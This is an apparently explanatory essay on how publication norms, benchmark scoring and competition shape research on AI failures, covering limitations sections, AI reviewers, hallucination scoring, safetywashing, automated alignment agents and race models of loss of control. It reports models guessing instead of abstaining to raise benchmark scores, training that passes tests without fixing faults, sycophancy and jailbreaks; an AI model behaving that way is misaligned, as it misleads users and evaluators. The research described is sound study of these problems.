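Thaeprasit and colleagues used a language model to split each section into separate statements and sort them into categories. People reviewed the new categories that the model proposed. In a test, the model's labels differed from people's labels about as much as people's labels differed from each other.

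The largest change was in statements about scope, meaning what a study did not cover. The share of sections with such a statement rose from about 30% in 2020 to more than 65% in 2025. The fastest-growing type concerned the size of the models tested, such as a statement that the experiments used only small models and that the findings may not hold for larger ones.

These are limitations rather than failure modes, because a reader learns that nobody has tested the method on large models but not how it would perform on them. Statements that a method performed poorly in some respect are closer to negative results, and they were much less common. In the ACL papers that Thaeprasit and colleagues compared by format, such statements appeared in 7.5% of long papers and 12.2% of short ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

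Scope statements may appeal to authors because they do little harm to a paper's chances of acceptance. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* points out that when a conference accepts a fixed share of papers, only a paper's rank against the others matters. If every paper must admit a limitation, admitting one can't put any paper at a disadvantage, but the choice of limitation still can. An author who fears the reviewers therefore has reason to choose a weakness that most other papers share, such as having tested only a few models.

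The figures fit that account but don't prove it. Thaeprasit and colleagues warn against concluding that the rule caused the shift towards scope. Large language models spread through the field at about the same time, and many researchers could not afford to test the biggest ones, so there may have been more gaps in scope to report. The early sections also came from the small minority of authors who volunteered them, while the later ones came from everybody, so the content could have changed even if no individual author wrote anything differently.

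Authors also tend to surround their limitations with more favourable statements. Thaeprasit and colleagues looked at the statements in these sections that were not limitations. Of those directly after a limitation, 40.2% concerned future work, compared with 32.8% when the team randomly shuffled the order within each section. Of those directly before one, 17.5% reported strong performance, compared with 11.8% after shuffling. That 17.5% rose to 23.3% when the limitation was that the method had performed poorly.

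The differences are modest, and the order of sentences doesn't reveal what an author intended. A plan to fix a problem can also be useful to whoever works on it next. In some papers, though, the plan replaces the admission. Thaeprasit and colleagues found 90 sections from 2025, 1.4% of that year's total, that contained no statement the model classed as a limitation. When they read these sections, they found some that described extending the work to other cases as future work, without acknowledging that the study had left those cases out. This resembles McDermott's example of a researcher who treated version II as if it were already written.

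Limitations sections include only what authors choose to report, and reviewers often find more. Al Azher and colleagues used a language model to extract limitations from papers and from public reviews of NeurIPS papers. They got an average of 8 from a paper and 10 from its reviews. The gap is at best a rough measure of what authors leave out, because each paper has several reviewers and their complaints aren't always right. Al Azher and colleagues also cite earlier research suggesting that authors hold back for fear of hurting their chances of publication, and that some write generic statements when they have to disclose limitations.

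### Impact statements and checklists at NeurIPS

In 2020, NeurIPS asked authors to add a statement on the broader impact of their work, including possible harms and benefits to society. It later moved to a checklist, which *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes as a series of yes/no questions about reproducibility, transparency and ethics. The checklist's subjects include limitations and negative effects on society.

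An impact statement and a Limitations section cover different things. The student's training method might work as intended and still help someone produce more convincing propaganda, and that risk belongs in an impact statement. If the method works in English but not in Thai, that belongs under limitations. Birhane and colleagues' finding that 98 of 100 papers never mentioned negative effects concerns the kind of disclosure made in impact statements, and all of those papers predate the NeurIPS requirement.

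A checklist is quicker to complete than a section of prose, and it can remind authors of problems they had overlooked. But readers can't learn what a paper's limitations are from a "yes" to the question of whether it discusses them. NeurIPS tells reviewers that answering "no" to some questions is typically not grounds for rejection. This makes it safer for authors to answer truthfully, but also easier for them to omit what the checklist asks about.

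In its checklist guidelines, NeurIPS (2022) acknowledged that authors might fear reviewers would treat "complete honesty about limitations" as grounds for rejection. It replied that it could be worse if reviewers found an unmentioned limitation, and promised to instruct them not to penalise honesty. Guidelines for one of its later tracks (NeurIPS, 2026) still said that authors should be "rewarded rather than punished" for being open about limitations. ACL and EMNLP also tell reviewers not to penalise limitations that authors discuss seriously, according to a comparison of guidelines in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026). These guidelines do not establish whether reviewers follow the instruction.

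### Whether honesty costs a paper

The best way to test whether stated limitations and negative results affect a paper's reviews would be to give reviewers the same paper with and without them. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, did this with AI models as the reviewers. Guo deleted these statements, typically about 1,300 characters, from each of 21 papers. For comparison, Guo also made versions that kept the statements but lost a similar amount of background text. Each model then estimated the paper's percentile rank among all submissions.

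Deleting the papers' admissions of weakness lowered their estimated rank by an average of 1.1 percentile points with two OpenAI models and 1.4 points with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, though both differences could be due to chance. Given that uncertainty, admitting weaknesses could have lowered a paper's rank by at most 0.1 points with the OpenAI models and 0.8 points with Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 would have accepted the same four papers with or without the admissions. In a separate set of reviews, recent Claude models in most cases listed honest reporting of limitations as a strength more than half the time.

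Papers whose main subject is a failure seem to get lower scores from AI reviewers. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) paired papers on subjects such as fairness risks, adversarial attacks and model limitations with papers that proposed a new method. Both papers in each pair had the same score from human reviewers at ICLR. On a scale from 1 to 10, two AI reviewers scored the failure papers 0.48 points lower on average, and a third scored them 0.31 points lower.

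Half a point can matter when the threshold for acceptance is 6, as it was in this simulation. It is nearly twice what papers gained when Li and colleagues had a language model polish 40% of each paper's text. After five rounds of revision based on the AI reviews, GPT-5.5's average score for a group of papers about failures and risks had fallen from 5.0 to 4.75, although human reviewers had accepted several of the papers. Li and colleagues suspect that the low scores come from training that teaches models to favour positive responses. The main simulation included only 100 human-written papers, and the failure papers were a subset of these.

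The two findings are compatible because Guo's papers each admitted some weaknesses alongside a main result, while Li and colleagues' papers had a weakness as the main result. AI reviewers may accept a paragraph of caveats as good practice and still consider finding a fault a smaller contribution than a new method. If so, students who submit a fault they found in a popular method are more at risk than those who add an honest Limitations section to a successful result.

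Neither experiment measured whether human reviewers have the same preferences. Li and colleagues matched papers on their human scores, so the AI penalty was in addition to any human bias against failure papers. Human reviewers may also react differently to disclosed limitations, since Guo cites earlier work showing that AI reviews repeat them more often than human reviews do.

AI reviewers already have some effect on real decisions. Every main-track paper at the AAAI 2026 conference received an AI review alongside the human ones. In a survey that Guo cites, 22.5% of respondents who reviewed for ICML that year under a rule against using language models said they had used one anyway.

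AI reviewers' standards can also change quickly between versions. On 183 randomly chosen submissions to ICLR, Guo found that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, favoured accepting 62%, while Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, favoured accepting 10%. A conference that tested one version for a bias against papers about failures would have to repeat the test on the next version.

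## How benchmarks decide which failures get studied

Reviewers and the teams that build models often rely on performance figures because they are easy to compare. When a team chooses data, design and training methods, it usually tries several options and keeps the one with the best benchmark score. The company publishes the score when it releases the model, and competitors try to beat that score. A failure that doesn't affect the score can remain through this process without anyone deciding that it is unimportant.

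Researchers can fix some failures by adding a separate test for them. Kalai and colleagues give the example of models that begin too many replies with "Certainly". A team can measure how often this happens and train the model to stop, with little effect on its other scores. Invented facts are harder to fix because a model that declines to answer when unsure scores lower on most benchmarks.

### Why guessing pays

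Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If someone asks a model for a stranger's birthday, a random guess has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while declining to answer always earns nothing. Guessing therefore scores better on average for any question where the model has some chance of being right.

Kalai and colleagues propose taking points away for wrong answers. The instructions would state a confidence threshold, t. A right answer would still earn 1 point and "I don't know" would earn 0, but a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its average score for answering is:

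expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, for example, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 60% confident can expect 0.6 points for answering under the usual rule. Under the proposed rule it can expect 0.6 − (0.4 × 3) = −0.6, so it should decline. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

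Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards, with tasks ranging from science questions to repairing software. Nine mark each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies from 1 to 10. Under its grading guide, "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts.

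Scoring rules matter for research because they can make an effective remedy look like a step backwards. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested this on four leading models with 4,326 factual questions. In their remedy, the model answers each question twice and declines if its two answers are inconsistent. The table shows the results without and with the remedy, as percentages of all questions. The percentages of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

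| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 43 → 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 5 → 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 2 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 7 → 14 |

The remedy cut GPT-5's wrong answers by about two-thirds, but a team that chose by accuracy would reject it for all four models. The same team would adopt it for all four if they scored each model by its right answers minus its wrong ones.

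The experiment doesn't show that any company has rejected a remedy for this reason, and companies don't always put accuracy first. On the same questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. OpenAI later released GPT-5-mini even though its accuracy was slightly lower. It made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question. Kalai and colleagues point out that making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up the capacity limit of a lift. They propose stating the penalty with each question so that a model can adjust. They concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model could do well on such a test and still misjudge the stakes in ordinary use.

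The penalty may also have no effect on a model's behavior. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested twelve versions of small open models. When the instructions stated a threshold of 0.75, the models declined an average of 20% of questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", the average rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased the share of questions declined, but that share fell by 0.8 percentage points. Apparently, the mention of abstaining changed the models' behavior, while the stakes had almost no effect.

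The four larger models in the table declined more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rose. But without the remedy, all four had negative average scores when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. A better scoring rule makes this overconfidence visible, but researchers still have to find a way to reduce it.

### New scoring rules since 2025

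Some newer benchmarks penalise wrong answers. The Omniscience Index does so with a rule that corresponds to a threshold of 0.5, and Kalai and colleagues note that Anthropic used the same rule for a "net score" in its report on Claude Opus 4.6. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), which argues for rewarding well-judged abstention, also lists FACTS among the benchmarks whose scoring takes abstention into account.

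These are mostly additions to the existing benchmarks, though, and Kalai and colleagues had asked for changes to the benchmarks that companies already compete on. They doubted that separate hallucination tests would be enough, since a model that guesses would still score higher on the others. Even a test designed to distinguish wrong answers from refusals can end up being used to compare accuracy. The questions in their experiment came from SimpleQA, which was not meant to have accuracy as its main result, but people often quote its accuracy figure.

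Separate tests may still have some effect. Google's hallucination rate fell steeply within about a year of the release of Artificial Analysis' test. Google may have been trying to improve its score on the test, or to reduce hallucinations for other reasons. Other companies' results varied widely in early 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, gives hallucination rates from 22% to 94% for 26 models on that test. If every company had been trying to lower its rate, fewer models would probably be near the top of that range.

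### Right once and right every time

Most benchmarks also score a single attempt at each question, or the best of several. A model that is right 97% of the time then seems to need little more work, and researchers have little reason to study the remaining 3%. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test built at Google to make those errors more visible. Its 544 prompts should be easy for most people. In one, the model has to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them.

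The prompts come in 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names, word order or the layout of a picture. Kelly and colleagues ran every prompt six times on each of 18 models. From the results, they calculated how often a model was right on a single try, and how often it would be right on all 16 tries if it attempted each of a family's four prompts four times.

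The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but they averaged only 86% when every try had to be right. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on the stricter measure. Differences between models were also larger on the stricter measure, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 29.4 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 6.6 points on single tries.

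The five best models' errors tend to recur on the same prompts, so these models get 16 out of 16 much more often than they would if their errors were random. A model that is right 97% of the time and makes random errors should get 16 out of 16 only about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). GPT-6.2 Astra's errors came almost entirely from about 2% of the prompts, which it got wrong nearly every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed on all six tries, and the rest came from prompts that it sometimes got right.

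Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability, because they answered correctly at least once in nearly every family. But one success in 16 tries is a lenient standard. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the models made very few errors on the other three prompts. The models probably could not handle something in that prompt, even though they could do similar tasks.

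The results also don't show that people are more reliable than models. Four people attempted each original prompt and were right 90.8% of the time, below the best models' score on single tries. Kelly and colleagues did not ask people to repeat the tasks or try the variants, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

The search for the benchmark's prompts began with posts on X and Reddit in which people had shared elementary mistakes by AI models. Every original prompt then had to be simple and relatable and to have "shock value", meaning that a leading model would look absurd if it failed. The benchmark leaves out image generation so that answers can be graded objectively. It includes only prompts that at least one model in a test group had failed, so the scores don't show how often models fail at everyday tasks. Of the 18 models in the results, 16 came out after the prompts were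 complete.

These are sensible choices for a benchmark, but they favour failures that are embarrassing and easy to grade. A model that omits an important exception from a contract summary might do more damage than one that miscounts mugs. But the omission would be less likely to go viral, and a grader would need to know the contract to notice it.

Once Kelly and colleagues could measure the failures, they could look for the causes. An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers to errors in visual perception. They also tested whether more reasoning before answering helped. Switching Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort raised its strict score on mathematical and rule-based tasks from 55% to 98%, but on visual tasks only from 67% to 70%. More reasoning, a general way to make models more capable, therefore removed most of the mathematical and rule-based failures but few of the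 visual ones. The visual failures seem to need research of their own, and teams that take this on now have a score to improve.

### Which scores companies publish

Companies publish results on capability benchmarks far more often than on safety benchmarks. Stanford HAI checked which benchmark results developers had reported for seven well-known models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. It covered nine capability benchmarks and nine for what it calls responsible AI, which includes safety, fairness and truthfulness. Developers had reported 36 of the 63 possible capability results (57%) but only 5 of the 63 possible responsible AI results (8%). Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with more than two responsible AI results. The 2024 and 2025 editions of Stanford HAI's report found a similar gap.

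Stanford HAI warns that this doesn't necessarily mean companies ignore these problems. Companies run their own tests and pay or ask people to attack their models, but rarely publish the results in a form that outsiders can compare. The 8% also depends on which nine benchmarks are on Stanford HAI's list. A company that publishes results from a different bias test still gets a blank for BBQ, the 2021 bias test on that list.

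The gap also has practical causes. Fairness may mean something different for a hiring tool than for a clinic, so it is difficult to devise one fairness score for every model. This explanation applies less to resistance to *jailbreaks*, prompts that try to get a model to ignore its safety rules. Stanford HAI considers tests of this resistance more widely applicable, but companies still differ in whether and how they report them.

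Independent testers measure some failures that companies may not report. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, several leading models earned ratings of "Good" or "Very Good" in normal use, but every model did worse when testers tried jailbreaks. A company could truthfully publish only the first result. Most public evaluation sites concentrate on reasoning, coding, mathematics and images, according to Stanford HAI, so their rankings put little pressure on companies to improve anything else.

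Companies' choice of which benchmarks to report probably affects research more than it affects readers of their announcements. If seven companies report the same coding benchmark, a researcher with a new training method can compare its results with all seven published scores in an afternoon. But a researcher working on bias may find that no two companies used the same test, and would have to run every model before comparing them.

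### When a safety score measures capability

Publishing more safety scores would help only if they measured something other than general ability, and *Safetywashing* found that many safety benchmarks mostly measure general ability. Scores on these benchmarks also rose with training compute, so a company can expect a better safety score just from training a larger model. The paper uses the term "safetywashing" for passing off such gains as progress on safety.

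"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" proposes counting something as a safety goal only if measurements can separate it from general capability. This would make it harder for companies to take credit for safety improvements that are by-products of more capable models. It would also direct researchers towards failures that larger models won't fix, where their work should make the most difference.

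Correlations across models can mislead. The companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety work, which would make both scores rise together even if capability did nothing for safety. Changing one thing about a single model is a better test. Kelly and colleagues did this by varying how much Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned, and the results differed for mathematics and vision.

If a failure disappears as models become more capable, users still benefit. Someone who asks for a birthday and gets the right date has no reason to mind that it came from a larger model. The argument in *Safetywashing* is about who deserves credit and where more research is needed, and a benchmark whose scores rise with capability can still be a good record of what users experience.

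Whether a failure can be separated from capability may depend on the score used. The share of all questions that a model gets wrong usually falls as it learns more facts, but its hallucination rate can rise, as it did from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. A researcher using the first measure might conclude that hallucination will go away as models improve, while the second would suggest that it needs separate work.

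Stanford HAI describes KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions about the difference between knowledge and belief. In some questions a person holds a false belief, and the model has to recognise that the person believes it. When the belief was someone else's, newer models were right 95% of the time, compared with 79% for older ones. When the belief was the user's, newer models were right only 62.6% of the time, up from 52.5%. Improvements in the newer models seem to have nearly solved the first version of the problem, but failures on the second are still common.

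Stanford HAI also reports studies in which training to improve one quality, such as safety, made others worse, including accuracy. A safety gain that lowers accuracy can't be a by-product of capability. A team that selects for accuracy will reject it, just as it would reject the remedy that made models answer twice.

### What automation favours

AI agents have begun to do some of the research on failures, and they depend on scores even more than people do. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents to work on ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed training methods and data to improve scores on several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general capability, so making the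 model more capable would not have been enough.

The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. They also did better than ideas from experienced researchers, and starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results. Training a model to raise a score can teach it to pass the test without fixing the fault, so Chen and colleagues checked the methods on a held-out benchmark, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvements carried over in each case, but the agents had worked on small open models, and the largest commercial models might respond differently.

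Agents do much worse when they have to judge research without a score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. The correct answer was the one experienced researchers preferred. To get reliable answers, Baig and colleagues had the researchers discuss their disagreements and kept only the judgements the researchers held with strong confidence. They estimate that an experienced researcher would pick the preferred proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

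In November 2026 Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models. Two scored close to 50%, and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below 50%. The test has only 92 pairs, so a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, and the newer models may not be worse judges than Fable 5. But the rerun gives no sign that models are getting better at this task as they improve at others.

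The human standard is also open to question. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the judges in *TASTE* had too few resources to reach a considered opinion. More basically, nobody has carried out all the proposals to see which produce better research. When a model disagrees with the experts, it may occasionally be right. There is no quick way to find out, which is a large part of why such judgements are difficult to automate.

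A study by Kirgis and others, summarised in MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), had agents run whole research projects. The agents received six days, thousands of dollars' worth of compute and the central questions from two unpublished papers. They completed the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The researchers who had written the original papers scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6. The causes included poor judgement of what would be publishable and a failure to abandon approaches that weren't working. Two projects are a small sample, but a benchmark score would have helped with these problems, because an agent that can measure its progress can tell when an approach has failed.

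This may explain why the agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment could beat experienced researchers even though models are poor judges of proposals. The agents could try many ideas and keep those that raised the scores, without needing to know in advance which were good. Mathematics offers a similar advantage, since a computer can check a finished proof, and AI has made some of its most impressive progress there.

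Automation should therefore make research cheaper mainly for failures that already have a good benchmark. Its effect on other failures is less clear. Human researchers might hand the measurable problems over to agents and spend more time on the rest. Funders and managers might instead put more money into measurable problems because they can see results sooner. Either way, creating a benchmark for a neglected failure is now more valuable, since agents can start working on the failure as soon as the benchmark exists.

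A benchmark can partly measure some failures that seem hard to score. Stanford HAI describes INTIMA, which tests how chatbots behave when people treat them as companions. It has 368 prompts and sorts the replies by whether they encourage the attachment or maintain some distance. In the four models tested, encouragement was more common. An agent could probably train a model to score better on INTIMA, but the benchmark scores only what the chatbot writes. The harm people worry about is to the user, who may see less of friends and family as a result. Studying that harm involves following real users, and an agent can't speed that up by running the study many times.

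## Why competition favours capability research

Studying a failure that is slow to appear or hard to score takes staff and compute that a company could have used to train a stronger model. If a rival trains that model instead, the careful company may lose its customers, and it will still suffer if the rival's system does serious damage. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of this problem. In nearly all of them, competition can push companies to move faster, but they differ on how strong that pressure is and what would weaken it.

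### A race with shared danger

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of this kind in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society as a whole. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions take time, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A disaster leaves every team with nothing, an assumption that *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) stresses when it restates the model.

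A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if another team does, where e measures how much the teams mind losing to each other. Suppose they know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the team in second place can overtake with a safety level just below s − Δ. It will hold back only if losing pays at least as well:

(1 − e) × s ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e

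With e = 1, a leader who is 0.3 ahead can choose a safety level of only 0.3, so the risk of disaster is 70%. If the teams minded losing half as much (e = 0.5), the leader could choose 0.6 and the risk would be 40%.

Extra teams increase the danger because they shrink the typical lead, and information increases it too. The table gives the risk when e = 1 and capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1.

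| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

A leading team that knows a rival is close has to cut precautions, and on average this adds more risk than leading teams remove by taking extra care when they know they are far ahead. The exact risk levels mean little because they depend on the model's assumptions. If capability could range up to 4, so that skill mattered more than skimping on safety, the risk with two teams would be 0% if they knew no one's capability, including their own, and 23% if they knew everyone's.

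The argument is strongest for failures whose damage spreads far beyond the company responsible. A chatbot that makes up birthdays mostly annoys its own users, who can switch to a competitor, so competition may well reward fixing that failure.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played in pairs and repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Their unsafe choices might have come from a personal taste for risk, the level of risk in the game, or their position in the race. As the title indicates, players took the unsafe option when they fell behind. The experiment does not establish whether company boards behave like players in a simple game.

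### When companies can respond to each other

Firms in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) choose once, like the teams in *Racing to the Precipice*, but they divide limited resources between speed and safety. The prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. In this model, if more firms share the same total resources, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises.

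When the number of firms in a market passes a critical level, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that dropped out would suffer the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win. When there are fewer firms than that, giving each one more resources can lower the risk, because they spend some of the extra on safety. Restricting compute could then backfire.

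*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down their capability development at any time. A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of safety research, rises at a fixed rate. While the more advanced firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's.

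Suppose that profits would grow by 10% a year if both firms raced, and that the threshold rises at half of racing speed. Staying level with the threshold would then reduce each firm's profit growth by 5 percentage points a year. Both would prefer that to racing if racing carried a risk equivalent to more than 5% a year, but this shared preference alone doesn't determine what they do. Racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low, and restraint is the only one when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, both outcomes are stable, so a firm that expects its rival to race will race too.

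In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes restraint harder, the opposite of what *Racing to the Precipice* might lead one to expect. A firm that can hide its progress builds a larger lead before its rival reacts, so it gains more by cheating. *Racing to the Precipice* models a single contest, with no later round in which to react. Real companies compete repeatedly, which is a reason to prefer Fudenberg and Koh's result. But firms in their model cannot raise the threshold faster by funding more safety research, since it rises at the same rate whatever they do. The model is therefore about how fast to go, and is of little use for studying how to divide a research budget.

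Competition can also slow firms down. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may release AI too early to gain an advantage, but may also wait for a rival to test the technology first. This incentive to wait seems more relevant to selling a new product than to training frontier models, where companies fear falling behind.

### Three companies and one market

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds a quantitative model of a race between three companies. It covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. If one company causes a loss of control over AI, all three lose everything. Each company chooses how much of its compute to use for capability research. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers.

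In this model an extra month of development lowers the danger, because researchers learn more about safety before each new level of capability arrives. Gan measures danger over the whole period as a *cumulative hazard*, H, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H) and e is the mathematical constant 2.718. A racing company will accept a month's delay only if it lowers H by at least:

0.0025 + 0.005 + 0.075 ≈ 0.083

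The 0.0025 is the cost of waiting a month longer for profits. The 0.005 comes from each company counting only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The 0.075 reflects the lower chance of winning the market. If the companies agreed on one pace, they would need a reduction of only 0.0025, since one of them would win the market at any pace.

The racing companies put 50% of their compute into capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they would put in 0.06%, take 69 months and face a 6% risk.

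Gan did not estimate from evidence how strongly companies compete for the market. Gan set the strength of competition at the level needed for companies in the model to choose 50%, so the result shows how strong competition would have to be to produce such a race. Gan also tested how much of the extra risk comes from competition. Removing competition first eliminates about 91% of the gap between 75% and 6%, but removing it after companies already count all the danger they cause eliminates only 39%. Competition and companies' failure to count all the danger they cause both add to the risk, and each makes the other's effect worse.

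The models also differ on whether one careful company can slow the others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down in response to a credible commitment. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize. In the baseline case, a small act of restraint has no effect on rivals, while a large one slows them somewhat but achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone.

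### Who pays for more safety research

Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* covers the same period but leaves out rivals. It models a single company that starts with 50% of its compute going to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. In its model, the pace of capability research varies with the square root of the compute it gets, so halving that compute only slows the research to about 71% of its former pace.

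Suppose a regulator requires the company to raise safety research from 5% to 15% of its compute. If the extra 10 percentage points come from capability research, the pace falls to √(40/50), or about 89%, of its original level. If they come from customers, the pace stays the same but customers lose 22% of their compute (10 of 45 points). Either way, safety compute triples but safety knowledge grows only about 37% faster, because the model assumes diminishing returns and assumes that half of the original learning happens without dedicated compute. The lengths and risks below come from putting these shares into Gan's equations.

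| | Starting point | Taken from capability research | Taken from customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability / safety / customers | 50 / 5 / 45 | 40 / 15 / 45 | 50 / 15 / 35 |
| Pace of capability research | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Length of takeoff period | 18 months | 19.3 months | 18 months |
| Customers' compute | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| Risk of catastrophe | 75% | 53% | 57% |

Taking compute from capability research lowers the risk more because it also gives safety researchers extra time. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will no longer need after the takeoff period.

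Whether it is better to take compute from customers or from capability research depends on how many of those chips customers could use. Gan compares the two by the hazard each removes per unit of customer services lost, starting from a safety share of about 15%. The ratio is 0.084 for compute taken from customers. For compute taken from capability research, it is 0.062 if customers could use 95% of all compute after the takeoff period, because delay then deprives them of a lot of services, and 0.111 if they could use only the 45% they had before. The two sources are equally good at 63.5%. Above that, customers should give up the compute, and below it, capability research should contribute too.

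The threshold is sensitive to the assumptions. If capability research began with more than 64% of compute, as one frontier company's accounts suggest it may, taking compute from it would do less harm than taking it from customers, no matter how much customers could use. The same is true if a regulator is willing to take a lot from customers, because each further cut hurts them more than the last.

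The timing of safety research also affects the risk. A constant 14.8% share of compute for safety, taken from customer services, lowers the risk from 75% to 57.7%. The best schedule Gan tested lowers it to 51% for the same total loss of services. That schedule gives safety more than a third of all compute at first and cuts its share to 5% by the halfway point in capability. Starting early works better because the knowledge gained helps with every later danger, and because customers lose less while models are weaker and chips are fewer.

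Gan describes these results as a scenario, not estimates of real risk. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026. The group chose the figure as an example and called itself highly uncertain. The example also assumes that strict regulation could reduce the risk to 40%, and Gan based the assumed productivity of safety research on that reduction. The fall to 51% therefore partly reflects a guess about how well safety measures work. If the starting risk is 25%, the same approach gives a fall to 14%.

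The assumption that the danger ends with the takeoff period matters even more. In a version where the danger continues, a constant safety share of 14.5% leaves the risk above 99%. The comparison between sources is more robust, because the threshold barely changes when the starting risk does.

### What share safety should get

In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* notes. In Gan's baseline, a third of research compute would be about 18% of all compute, compared with 5% at the start.

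The AI Futures Project proposes a stricter rule, under which frontier companies would have to use, for example, at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research. That would leave at most 5% for capability research, so safety would get at least five-sixths of all research compute. An auditor could struggle to tell the two kinds of research apart, especially given the spillover between them. The group therefore proposes that companies publish the code and results of their safety work, with limited exceptions. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would then be paying for research that its competitors could copy. The group acknowledges that companies might keep their best methods out of published experiments, which would make the safety research less useful. It suggests starting with a safety minimum of about 5% and raising it if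 the system works.

Gan's race model shows why the minimum for customers matters. If every company has to give safety 25% but can divide the rest freely, capability research rises from 50% to 75% and the risk falls only to 53.6%. Customers get nothing, which is unrealistic and happens because the model leaves out revenue from them, but a real company could still shift some resources from customers to capability research. Adding the 70% minimum for customers prevents this, and Gan's equations then give a takeoff period of about 33 months and a risk of about 12%. The true effect would probably be smaller, because the AI Futures Project expects some of the safety research to advance capabilities as well.

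The group also objects that fixed shares slow progress most at low levels of capability. It would rather have the extra time later, when the danger is greater and stronger AI could help with safety research. It would ultimately prefer a limit on each company's risk, estimated by outside assessors. Gan's schedules, by contrast, concentrate safety compute early. The disagreement depends largely on whether safety research becomes more productive as models improve. In the baseline, Gan assumes that it doesn't. Safety's share should rise relative to customers' only if that productivity more than triples over the takeoff period.

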